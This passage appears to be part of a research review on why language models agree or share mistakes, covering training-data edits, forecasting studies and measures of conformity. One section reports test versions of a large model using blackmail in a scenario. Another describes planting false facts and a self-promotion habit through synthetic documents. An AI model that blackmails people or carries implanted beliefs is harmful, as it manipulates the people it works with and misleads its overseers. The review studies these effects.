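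Nadkarni and colleagues' searches were imprecise. GPT-5 checked a sample of the matched documents and found that only 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and the search method. The researchers also left all earlier training text in place. Another way to find documents is to estimate how much each one influenced the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) tests this with planted errors, such as examples that replace Italy with Canada. Retraining without the ten examples per name that had the highest estimated influence reduced the false answers more than retraining without examples chosen by simpler methods.

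Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed text more thoroughly in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on Persian, after removing text about 500 facts from the whole Persian corpus. Each test question had five options, with wrong answers that were close to the truth.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
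|---|---|---|
| Complete corpus | None | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that mention neither | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| No Persian text at all | – | 26.0% |

The control in the fourth row shows that the loss came from removing the relevant text and not simply from having less text. The second row shows how easily a search misses evidence. A document can name a person in one sentence and give their birthplace in the next, so removing only sentences that contain both leaves much of the information behind.

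Some of what remained in the third row came from English. With every Persian mention gone, the model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English, but on only 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. For the model with no Persian training, the two figures were nearly equal. Transfer was weak for subjects with Persian roots, which are rare in the English corpus.

A model can also guess from clues. It may place someone with a Persian name in Iran without having learned anything about that person. Accuracy in the third condition rose from 32.4% to 42.4% when the wrong options were random, which made such clues more helpful. Two models could easily make the same guess, so a test of agreement also needs wrong options that fit the clues.

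*Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides the clearest case of inference. It further trained GPT-3.5 on distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food, although no training document identified City 50337 as Paris. Two models trained on distances from Paris to entirely different sets of cities could both identify it this way, because only Paris fits either set of distances. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on more complex problems.

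It is harder to tell how often this happens with ordinary text. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and compared it with one retrained without certain articles. Some facts that appeared in only one of the removed articles survived in the retrained model. The researchers call these facts "inferred", since the model might derive them from general knowledge or a similar article. But a fact counts as surviving if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than it gives plausible wrong answers on average, which can happen by chance. Their automated check for facts that appear in several articles could also have missed a restatement.

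### Whether an edit survives post-training

People use models that have gone through post-training, which could weaken or hide the effect of an edit to the pretraining text. Checking this normally means repeating post-training after every edit. In October 2026, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, proposed a shortcut called grafting. They train the model from before post-training on synthetic documents, record how its parameters change, and add the same changes to the finished assistant:

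$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta_{\text{assistant}}+(\theta_{\text{edited base}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The researchers installed five false facts in Qwen3-14B this way. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how strongly a model's answers supported them, the grafted model scored 82, the assistant trained directly on the documents scored 93, and the unedited assistant scored 10.

Direct training had more side effects than grafting. In other experiments, the researchers installed habits such as self-promotion using documents that mention invented companies and people. Directly trained models also came to treat unrelated fictions as real. They gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for grafted models and 1% for the original. An edit that spreads like this could change agreement on questions unrelated to the edited fact.

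Nutter and colleagues trained an update that makes OLMo-3-32B favour animal welfare and added it to checkpoints from every later stage of training. The update worked on all of them, but less strongly than direct training. On the final version of the standard assistant, favouring animal welfare scored 42 out of 100 with the added update, compared with 57 after direct training.

Grafting can also overstate the effect of a pretraining edit. One experiment used a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained, before its post-training, on documents setting out good values for an AI system. The table shows how often versions of this model used blackmail in a test scenario.

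| | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the documents | 19% | 37% | 45% |
| Trained with the documents | 0% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Documents' effect grafted on afterwards | – | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Post-training undid much of the documents' effect, but it didn't weaken the graft because the researchers added the graft afterwards. Two assistants that agree after receiving similar grafts might therefore have agreed less if the same documents had been in their pretraining text.

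Factual claims may survive post-training better than behaviour does. Nutter and colleagues also included the animal-welfare documents in a Qwen model's training data, then gave the model a small round of post-training. The finished model still gave the documents' invented companies and people about a 95% chance of being real, compared with 53% for a control model. But it scored only 46 on the habit, closer to the control's 29 than to a grafted model's 72.

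### Ten models trained on the same reactions

In another study from October 2026, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues trained ten models on the same new text. The models came from three families and had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The text consisted of about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable, worthless or lovable. The reactions almost never named the belief.

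The researchers then tested each model on situations with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted only the kinds of question the training text hadn't covered, such as how a person copes or how they explain an event. Before training, models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the reply for the belief they had been trained on 31% to 41% of the time, and all ten models chose it more often than before.

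Copying explains little of this shift. None of the 576 test replies appeared in the training text, and models trained on neutral reactions to the same events didn't show the shift. The trained models also moved towards the specific belief they were trained on, not only towards its positive or negative tone. When a model chose a reply of the same tone as its training, it picked the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split among the three beliefs of that tone. The exception was training on the belief of being unlovable, which moved models more towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable".

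The training also affected answers to factual questions. In five sets of trained models, those trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to believe the opposite, on questions that both could answer correctly. Shared text on one subject could therefore lead two models to both answer "I don't know" to questions on another.

These results show that the same text can push different models towards the same unstated belief, but Wu and colleagues didn't report how often two models chose the same reply. Agreement may have increased only slightly. If two models independently choose the trained belief 36% of the time and the other five equally often, they match on $0.36^2+5\times0.128^2=21\%$ of the questions, compared with 17% if they choose at random. The study also can't show why the models generalised in the same way. They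 may have learned which beliefs people tend to hold together, or learned this from psychology texts that describe the theory behind the test.

### Editing one corpus, both or neither

To turn such experiments into a test of agreement, a researcher would train two models, A and B, and compare their answers when neither corpus, only one of them, or both contain the edit. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that A and B give answer $i$ without the edit, and $p'_i$ and $q'_i$ the probabilities with it. Independent runs match with probability $\sum_i p_iq_i$. If $M$ is the match rate in each condition, then

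$$M_{\text{both}}-M_{\text{A only}}-M_{\text{B only}}+M_{\text{neither}}=\sum_i(p'_i-p_i)(q'_i-q_i).$$

The right-hand side contains only the changes the edit caused. If both models favour some answer for a reason the edit doesn't affect, such as their design, that preference cancels out. The result is large when the edit shifts both models towards the same answer, and zero when it leaves either model's answers unchanged.

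The numbers in this example are invented. The edit replaces the true answer with the same falsehood in every document that a search finds. Without the edit, each model gives the true answer 80% of the time, the falsehood 10% of the time, and scattered answers that never match another model's the remaining 10% of the time. In the first case, a model trained on the edited corpus gives the true answer 20% of the time and the falsehood 70% of the time. In the second, the rest of the corpus mostly preserves the true answer, so the model gives it 70% of the time and the falsehood 20% of the time.

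| | Match rate: neither edited | One edited | Both edited | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the edited documents | 65% | 23% | 53% | 72 points |
| Rest of the corpus preserves the answer | 65% | 58% | 53% | 2 points |

With one corpus edited, the match rate in the first case is $0.8\times0.2+0.1\times0.7=23\%$. Editing both corpora gives 53% in either case, so a study that left out the condition with one edited corpus would find the same fall in agreement in both, even though nearly all the matches are on the falsehood in the first case and on the truth in the second.

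If the edits to the two corpora use different wording and documents, a large combined effect would show that a shared claim is enough to produce agreement without a shared document. A small effect is harder to interpret, because documents the edits missed, related facts or the models' design could all have preserved the original answer.

No published study appears to have compared two language models in all these conditions. The closest precedent, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), used much simpler programs that predict things like a person's employment or credit risk. The researchers trained groups of these programs either on the same sample of people or on samples from the same source with no people in common. Sharing a sample generally made the programs more likely to all fail on the same person, although their individual error rates were nearly the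 same either way. The effect shrank as the samples grew. Each program in a group predicted something different about a person, so failing together didn't mean giving the same answer.

*Double Trouble* comes closer for language models, but it changes whole sets of documents and compares representations. Replacing shared English documents with separate ones had no consistent effect on how much bilingual models' representations differed from those of English-only models.

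A direct test need not be too expensive to run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running many independent experiments within one training run, and it reproduced the results of five earlier studies that way. A researcher could randomly divide 1,000 facts into four groups, then edit the first group in model A's corpus, the second in model B's and the third in both, leaving the fourth unchanged. Two training runs would cover every condition, and repeating them with other seeds would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. The main risk is that edits affect facts in other groups, just as the documents about invented companies made Harry Potter seem real.

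## Do models agree about outcomes that none of them could have read?

An experimenter who edits a corpus can't be sure of finding every document that reveals an answer. Questions about the future avoid this problem. If two models forecast an election held after both their training cutoffs, neither corpus contains the result, so neither model can have copied it.

Models that could not have read an outcome can still have copied the same way of guessing it. Their training data presumably contain the same polls, commentary and observation that incumbents usually win. Two models that rely on this material may give the same forecast and both be wrong. They may also agree because their forecast is the best anyone could have made at the time. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether models share mistakes, which is harder to measure than it seems.

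### Why forecast errors correlate without any shared mistake

Studies usually code an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and define a forecaster's error as the stated probability minus the outcome. They then check whether two models' errors rise and fall together across many questions.

Two forecasters' errors can correlate even when neither has made a mistake, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose both forecasters give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Each forecaster's error is -0.5 if it lands heads and 0.5 if it lands tails, so their errors correlate perfectly.

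The same thing happens with less perfect forecasters. Let $\pi$ be the best probability anyone could state with the information available, and $o$ the outcome. Two forecasters know $\pi$ up to independent noise, so they state $\pi+n_1$ and $\pi+n_2$. Their errors are

$$e_1=(\pi-o)+n_1,\qquad e_2=(\pi-o)+n_2.$$

The term in brackets is luck, and it is identical in both errors. Its variance $V$ is the average of $\pi(1-\pi)$ over the questions. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then

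$$\text{correlation of errors}=\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2}.$$

If $V=0.20$ and forecasts are typically off by 15 percentage points ($\sigma^2=0.0225$), the correlation is $0.20/0.2225\approx0.90$. The correlation is higher for better forecasters, reaching 0.99 when they are typically off by only 5 points.

A high correlation of errors doesn't make a second forecaster useless, either. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity for the average $\bar p$ of $B$ forecasts:

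$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac1B\sum_b(p_b-o)^2-\frac1B\sum_b(p_b-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term is the gain from averaging, and it depends only on how much the forecasts differ. In the example, each forecaster scores 0.2225 and their average scores about 0.211. Even though the errors correlate at 0.90, averaging removes half of the noise, which is the most that adding a second independent forecaster can do.

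### Measuring against a market price

A better measure compares the models' forecasts with a reference forecast instead of the outcome. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. If $m$ is the price, researchers can check whether two models' deviations, $p_1-m$ and $p_2-m$, go in the same direction. When the price is close to the event's true probability $\pi$, luck in the outcome no longer affects the measure, and deviations that are only independent noise have a correlation near zero. The combined forecast of a well-calibrated crowd, whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, would also work as the reference.

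Any error in the price enters both models' deviations, so the deviations correlate somewhat even if the models are independent. If the price is typically off by 5 points and the models by 15, the correlation is $0.0025/(0.0025+0.0225)=0.10$. If the price is as noisy as the models, it is 0.50. Heavily traded markets are therefore the best reference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained on the prices of such markets also forecast better than models trained on final outcomes, which depend partly on chance.

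The date of the price matters too. If a candidate withdraws after the models' training cutoffs, the price may fall to 1% while both models still give 60%. They then share a large deviation from the price only because their training data predates the withdrawal. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) avoided this by using the last price before each model's training cutoff. Even with these older prices, the Brier scores of 15 models were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's, so a lack of recent news doesn't fully explain why the models did worse.

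The reference must also be independent of the models. If traders consult chatbots, the price will move towards the models' forecasts and hide what the models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this effect in 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. After adjusting for the crowd's movement towards the eventual outcome, the study found no clear movement towards the models' forecasts, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

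Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, scored four recent models by how far their forecasts were from the price in markets that were still open. A model's forecast tended to be further from the price when the model had misremembered the results of similar past events. Because the study compares models on the same market, it helps explain why they differ but not why they might be wrong together. The same data could show whether two models deviate from the price in the same direction.

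### Three models and 568 resolved questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also reports the average error correlation of 0.77 between three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 Metaculus questions. It concludes that the three models amount to a single source with some noise, and contrasts their correlation with values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But 0.77 is lower than the 0.90 expected from the two invented forecasters who share no mistakes. The human figures are a fair comparison only if they come from similar yes-or-no questions.

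The published figures allow a rough estimate of how correlated the models' errors would be without luck. After subtracting each model's average bias, the variance of its errors is about 0.163, and a correlation of 0.77 means that two models share about 0.125 of this. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084. If the crowd's forecasts stand in for the best possible ones, luck accounts for 0.084 of both the total and the shared variance. That leaves 0.041 shared out of 0.079, a correlation of about 0.5. The models therefore seem to share some mistakes, or at least to lack some of the same information, since the crowd could follow the news.

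This estimate assumes that the models had no information that the crowd lacked, which is doubtful because many of the questions had resolved before the models' training cutoffs. In one of the study's analyses, 199 of the 259 questions had resolved before November 2022, when none of the three models existed yet.

The study tried to remove leaked questions, whose results were probably in the models' training data. It dropped the 154 questions for which all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%, and the correlation stayed almost unchanged at 0.78. However, this filter misses a leaked question if any model gave the correct outcome a lower probability, even if the others had memorized the result. It also removes easy questions that the models could have answered by reasoning.

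Because it removes only successes, it makes the models look worse on the remaining questions. GPT-4o's Brier score rose from 0.183 to 0.242 and Gemini's from 0.182 to 0.248, both hardly better than always predicting 50%. Selecting questions by date would avoid this, since dates don't depend on the models' answers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also infers that models inherited human biases from their training text, which might explain their shared mistakes. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT, the models' average errors in five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the human crowd. The inference is plausible, but chance could also contribute to this correlation. If unusually many technology events happened by luck, both the crowd and the models would appear to have underestimated technology. The correlation is also based on only five areas, and on later questions it was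 -0.28.

### Squared errors before and after a cutoff date

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* gave four Claude models and two Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search. It compared questions that resolved by the end of 2024 with questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward. For each pair of models, it correlated their squared errors, which show how wrong each model was but not in which direction.

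| Pairs of models | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| One Claude and one Qwen model | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All 15 pairs | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The study describes the later markets as coming after every Claude model's cutoff, but its own list of cutoffs contradicts this. Only Opus 4.1, with a cutoff of March 2025, clearly fits. Sonnet 4.5's cutoff is July 2025, Opus 4.6's is August 2025 and Sonnet 4.6's is January 2026. Both Sonnet models answered 1,144 markets that resolved after Sonnet 4.5's cutoff, and 480 of these resolved before Sonnet 4.6's cutoff. Sonnet 4.6's training data could therefore have included the results of about two fifths of them.

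The correlation may have risen partly because the Claude models couldn't recall results from the later period. The Qwen models' cutoff is about October 2023, so a Claude model could have read many results from 2024 that a Qwen model could not. This would make their errors less alike in the earlier period, even if both guessed the same way when they didn't know the result. But the Claude models' Brier scores were no better in the earlier period, so memory can't have helped them much overall.

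A change in the mix of questions could also have produced the rise. Suppose two forecasters know only how often the rarer of the two outcomes occurs, and each independently states a probability 15 points above or below that rate. When the rate is 37%, the average squared error is 0.16 if the rarer outcome doesn't occur and 0.42 if it does. When the rate is 31%, those averages are 0.12 and 0.50. The outcome then affects both forecasters' errors more, so the correlation between their squared errors rises from 0.43 to 0.62.

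The study's figures for the variance of outcomes imply rates of about 37% in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. With those rates, this simple model nearly reproduces the overall rise from 0.42 to 0.62, although its forecasters share no mistakes. It can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts a similar rise for every pair, but the correlation between the two Qwen models barely changed. Still, the rise by itself is not good evidence that models share more mistakes when they can't remember the answer.

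### Live forecasts of the 2026 World Cup

The most reliable way to prevent leakage is to collect forecasts before the event. Two groups did this for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup.

In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict the 90-minute result of each match. The models picked the same result in 76.0% of matches but were right only 63.9% of the time on average. Always picking the bookmakers' favourite would have been right 64.4% of the time, and each model picked the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches.

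If six models independently backed the favourite 88% of the time, all six would do so in only 46% of matches. That comparison exaggerates how surprising the agreement is, because some favourites are so strong that any sensible forecaster would back them. The models also shared information when they made their forecasts, since they all received the same notes on the teams and the same bookmaker's handicap, and could search the web.

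In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models agree because they read the same news and odds before a match. They asked seven models from American, Chinese and French companies for the probabilities of match results, with and without web search, and gave them little more than the teams' names and the time and place of the match. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Their forecasts were no more alike with web search than without it, so what the models had learned in training was enough to make them agree, and reading the same news and odds can't be the main cause.

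Shortly before kick-off, Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search was about as accurate as the bookmakers' closing odds, with a Brier score of 0.497 against 0.498 (for three possible results, the scale runs from 0 to 2). Two models with accurate information about the teams' strength will give similar probabilities, so a correlation of 0.943 could come from world structure, shared text or both. Checking whether the models deviate from the odds in the same direction could help to separate the two explanations.

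All 28 forecasts, covering every combination of model, prompt and web access, picked Portugal to win Group K, but Colombia won it. If Portugal was the favourite, good forecasters would all have picked it and been wrong. In ten of the other groups, all 28 forecasts were correct. If 12 favourites each have a 90% chance of winning, we should expect about one upset.

An apparent bias against draws may have a similar explanation. Wang and colleagues' models each predicted between 8 and 14 draws, while 27 matches ended in one. A draw is seldom the most likely result, so a forecaster who must name one result will rarely choose it. Schröder and colleagues' models gave draws an average probability of 24.7%, which was not detectably different from the actual share of draws.

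### What averaging can reveal

Averaging many forecasts cancels independent noise but not shared mistakes, so the score of the average is a test for them. Douven's study provides this score for 15 models on questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Of these questions, 94 resolved after 1 September 2025, later than every model's stated cutoff.

On these 94 questions, the average forecast of the 15 models had a Brier score of 0.313. A forecaster with no information could have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time, so bad luck is a poor explanation. Independent noise is also a poor explanation, because averaging should have cancelled most of it. The models must often have been too confident in the same wrong direction. With so few questions, it is uncertain how far above 0.25 the score would be on a larger set, but this result is better evidence of shared mistakes than any correlation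 of errors.

The rest of the study shows how much leakage can distort such comparisons. All 11 models that could be tested were more accurate on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The averaged forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than that of ten large commercial models on the initial set of 208 questions. The gap was only 8.9% on the 94 later questions, so much of the larger models' apparent forecasting skill was probably memory.

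Mistakes that follow a pattern can be useful. Douven fitted a weighted combination of the 15 models to older questions. Nine models received negative weights, so a high forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast. This combination scored 0.241 on the later questions. The larger weights tended to go to models whose errors were less like the others', rather than to those that were most accurate on their own.

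Aitchison and colleagues found a similar advantage for unusual models. They used 113 Metaculus questions that resolved between May and July 2025, after the cutoffs of all five models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 and a model the researchers trained for forecasting differed more from Gemini. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

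Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, although Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself. On this scale, always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. The study reports no margins of error for these small differences. The models also appear to have used the same research notes, which could have made their forecasts more alike than training alone would have.

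Models' errors are evidently not identical. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts on unresolved questions. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, a weighted combination of two weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so some pairs could have done well by luck, even though the researchers learned the weights from separate data. Some forecasters differ only in their prompt or the information they received, so the useful differences need not come from different training.

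### Two judges of web pages

Researchers can also measure agreement without using the outcome by asking models to choose between two options and comparing their choices directly. Dooskin (2026) did this in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* with A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and counts which version leads to more purchases or sign-ups. The models saw screenshots of both versions and predicted the winner.

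On 159 tests, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where chance would give 0. Their kappas with the real results were only 0.21 and 0.18. If the two models had nothing in common except this weak agreement with the real results, their kappa with each other would be about $0.21\times0.18\approx0.04$, so almost all of their agreement must have another cause.

Repeating the question didn't help. Dooskin took 16 votes from each judge on every test, but the votes were so alike that they carried only about as much information as two independent votes. In a separate set of tests, Flash's unanimous choices matched those of an earlier run in all 31 cases where both runs were unanimous. But Flash's agreement with the real results was slightly below chance, with a kappa of -0.10 over its 33 unanimous choices in that set.

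The study has some weaknesses. Both judges come from Google, so they may share far more training data and methods than models from rival companies would. The marketing agency that supplied the tests has published its case library, so the models could have read about some of the tests, although this seems to have hardly helped, given their scores. The results come from a company that sells such predictions, but they are mostly unfavorable to its product.

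Human experts showed the same pattern when fifteen people with at least two years' experience of A/B testing judged 50 of the tests. They agreed with one another (kappa 0.53), but their agreement with the real results was at about chance level (kappa -0.03). Dooskin attributes the agreement among both people and models to the same folk wisdom about what makes a good web page. Models could easily have learned it from what marketers write. A direct check would be to see whether the models choose the same losing pages as the experts.

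Post-training could also make models guess alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after they were trained on judgments of which of two replies is better. The correlation between the errors of repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. Despite the title, the questions were about common misconceptions, not future events, and all the runs came from Tulu 3. No one has yet tested whether such training makes different companies' models share mistakes about the future.

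## Do models agree when a question has no correct answer?

A forecast eventually proves right or wrong, so two models may agree on it because both judged the situation well. But "Name a tree" has many correct answers, including oak, maple and baobab, so two models that both say "oak" haven't discovered the same fact. Their agreement must come from shared text, similar post-training, or preferences common to the people who wrote the text and rated the models' replies. Researchers can use questions like this as a control to measure how much models agree when there is no single correct answer to find.

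The control is imperfect because facts can influence an answer without making it the only correct one. Perhaps models name oaks because oaks are common.

### One word from an open category

For the One-Word Census, Parikh asked 105 models to name a tree, to name something from each of 94 other categories, such as tools and condiments, and simply to pick a word. Most models answered each prompt eight times. "Hammer" was as dominant among tools as "oak" was among trees, with 95% of the answers, and "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer took at least 80% of the total. Some of these prompts are weak controls because one answer does stand out in the world, as Everest does among mountains, where it made up 96% of the answers. "Pick a word" is a better control, and 46% of the answers to it were "serendipity". The one-word limit didn't create the pattern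 for trees, since "oak" came first in 95% of replies without it.

When models avoid the favourite answer, they mostly choose the same second option. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", and "broccoli" made up 83% of the vegetable answers other than "carrot". These shares come from few answers, though. Only about 66 of the 828 vegetable answers weren't "carrot", so seven models that always say "broccoli" could account for most of those.

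To compare models, Parikh scored each answer by how rarely the other models gave it:

$$-\log_2\frac{\text{times other models gave this answer}+1}{\text{number of other models' answers}+\text{number of distinct answers}}.$$

An answer that 95% of the other models give scores less than 0.1 bits, and one that 1% give scores about 6.6 bits. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30. Models from the leading American companies averaged 1.54 and those from Chinese companies averaged 1.59, while models that hobbyists had adapted or developers had tuned to play characters averaged 2.50.

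Parikh concludes that heavily post-trained assistants conform most, but they also differ from the other models in size and age. Some of the gap comes from randomness in how models pick their words. When Parikh requested each model's most probable answer, WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, which moved it from one of the least conformist models to the most conformist of all. More post-training doesn't always increase conformity. Two DeepSeek models built from the same base model (the text predictor before post-training) scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, and the later model had the higher, less conformist score.

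### Is "oak" just a common or typical answer?

"Oak" might be a common word, a common tree, or the tree that people think of first. Each possibility needs its own test.

Parikh took word frequencies from a database that combines several kinds of text. In just 14 of 96 categories, the models' favourite answer was also the word with the highest frequency in the database among those they gave. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models gave it just 4 times in 828. If models had chosen answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12% of answers, but it averaged 63%.

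This rules out only the simplest text-based explanation. Writers often use "potato" in recipes without giving it as an example of a vegetable. A better test would count how often each word appears in an open corpus as an example of its category, in phrases like "trees such as oaks".

The right test of typicality is a comparison with people. Around 2004, psychologists had asked American students to list members of 20 of the same categories. Parikh took each student's first answer, and "oak" made up 31% of the answers for trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'.

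A model that always gave the most typical answer would turn a 36% favourite into a 100% favourite, so higher concentration alone doesn't refute typicality. But such a model should have the same favourites as people, and when Parikh gave each model one vote, the top answers matched in only 5 of 14 categories. Models also rarely gave some answers that were popular with people. "Orange" was 14% of the students' fruits but only 3 of the models' 828. A broader group of people might match the models better, since students' answers reflect where they live. When asked for a country, 66% of students named the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers.

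To test whether models say "oak" because oaks are numerous, researchers would have to compare the models' answers with forest surveys, or ask in the languages of places with few oaks. The census was entirely in English. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compared the names that 20 models gave to story characters in four languages. The most common names differed between languages and between models, so not every kind of arbitrary choice produces agreement as strong as that on "oak".

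New human answers to compare with models' answers are becoming hard to collect. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time, from 15 models, compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so the models may be matching human habits. The researchers tried to collect metaphors from people online, but gave up because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions.

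### Which sentences in a document matter most?

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, tested a less trivial choice by having 18 models rank every sentence in each of 120 web documents by importance. They took the top fifth as each model's selection and compared these selections with sentences that readers had highlighted for their own purposes on a social highlighting platform.

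Both authors work for Glasp, and one operates the platform that supplied the data. The study relies on the operator's statement that readers rarely see one another's highlights. If readers saw them more often, some would probably copy, which would raise agreement among people and make the gap between models and people look smaller than it is.

Raw overlap is misleading here because many important sentences come early. Two selections that both favour the opening paragraphs will overlap even if they have nothing else in common. The researchers therefore calculated how much overlap to expect from position and length. They repeatedly replaced each selected sentence with a random one from nearby in the document and of similar length, without letting two choices land on the same sentence. If $A$ and $B$ are two selections of $b$ sentences, and $A'$ and $B'$ are their randomised versions, then

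$$\text{excess agreement}=\frac{|A\cap B|-\text{average of }|A'\cap B'|}{b}.$$

In a typical document of 70 sentences, each selection contains 14. Two readers' selections have 4.1 sentences in common, where position and length alone would produce 3.5. GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 5's have 8.7 in common, where position and length alone would produce 5.9. The differences are 0.6 and 2.8 sentences, which divided by 14 give an excess agreement of about 0.04 for the readers and 0.20 for the models.

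GPT-5.4 and Claude agree unusually closely. Median agreement across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, compared with 0.040 for two readers. The method seems to remove the effect of position, since every comparison with randomly selected sentences came within 0.006 of zero.

### Other explanations for the models' agreement

Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested several other reasons why models might choose the same sentences.

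| Possible explanation | Comparison | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A model always selects the same sentences | GPT-5.4 asked twice | 0.272, so its two selections still differ |
| The exact wording of the prompt | GPT-5.4 with a reworded prompt | 0.248, or 91% of its agreement with itself |
| Any two ranking methods would agree | Ten pairs of older, simpler methods | Median of -0.002 |
| One company's style | Models from different companies | Median of 0.089, up to 0.259 |
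| National data or style | Different countries against the same country | Medians of 0.095 and 0.090 |

The researchers count the last result as evidence against a shared corpus as the cause, because pairs of models from different countries agreed at least as much as pairs from the same country. But a company's location is weak evidence of what its models were trained on. American, Chinese and French developers can all download Common Crawl and train on the output of one another's models. The documents were also public web pages, so models from any country may have been trained on them and on pages that quote them. The researchers had planned to include Olmo 3, whose training corpus is public, but no service offered it. They acknowledge that they can't show that models trained on a different corpus would still agree.

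The models also shared a task, while the readers did not. When the researchers asked one model to predict what readers would highlight, instead of what was important, its selections agreed with each other only 39% as much as usual. So some of the gap between models and people could come from giving every model the same goal.

Each model also supplied its top choices, while readers who had highlighted too many sentences had theirs cut at random. Cutting GPT-5.4's and Claude's choices at random too reduced their agreement from 0.203 to 0.122. If the median pair's agreement fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.056, not far above the readers' 0.040.

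There may also be a correct answer to which sentences in an article are important, since one that states the conclusion arguably matters more than an anecdote. "Name a tree" is a cleaner control for that reason. Nakayashiki and Watanabe reject the idea that models are converging on the truth, because no model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other. But readers highlight what is useful to them, so their choices don't establish which sentences are important.

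### Larger and newer models

Excess agreement on important sentences rose with the models' size and release year. The median was 0.041 for two small models and 0.164 for two of the most capable. It rose from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026, while agreement with readers rose from 0.013 to 0.037. The study can't separate the effects of size and year, because half of its 2026 models were leading models and none of its 2024 models were. Four more OpenAI models, added later, showed no steady rise with release date, but they were released only months apart.

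*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in 68 models released between 2023 and 2026. The researchers asked the models for unusual uses of everyday objects and measured the distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 other open-ended prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The researchers couldn't rule out shared training data, or training on other models' output, as the cause. Parikh's one-word answers show a less consistent pattern. Newer models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba conformed more, but several recent Claude models conformed less, and there was no clear overall trend once Parikh separated small models from large ones.

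### Before and after post-training

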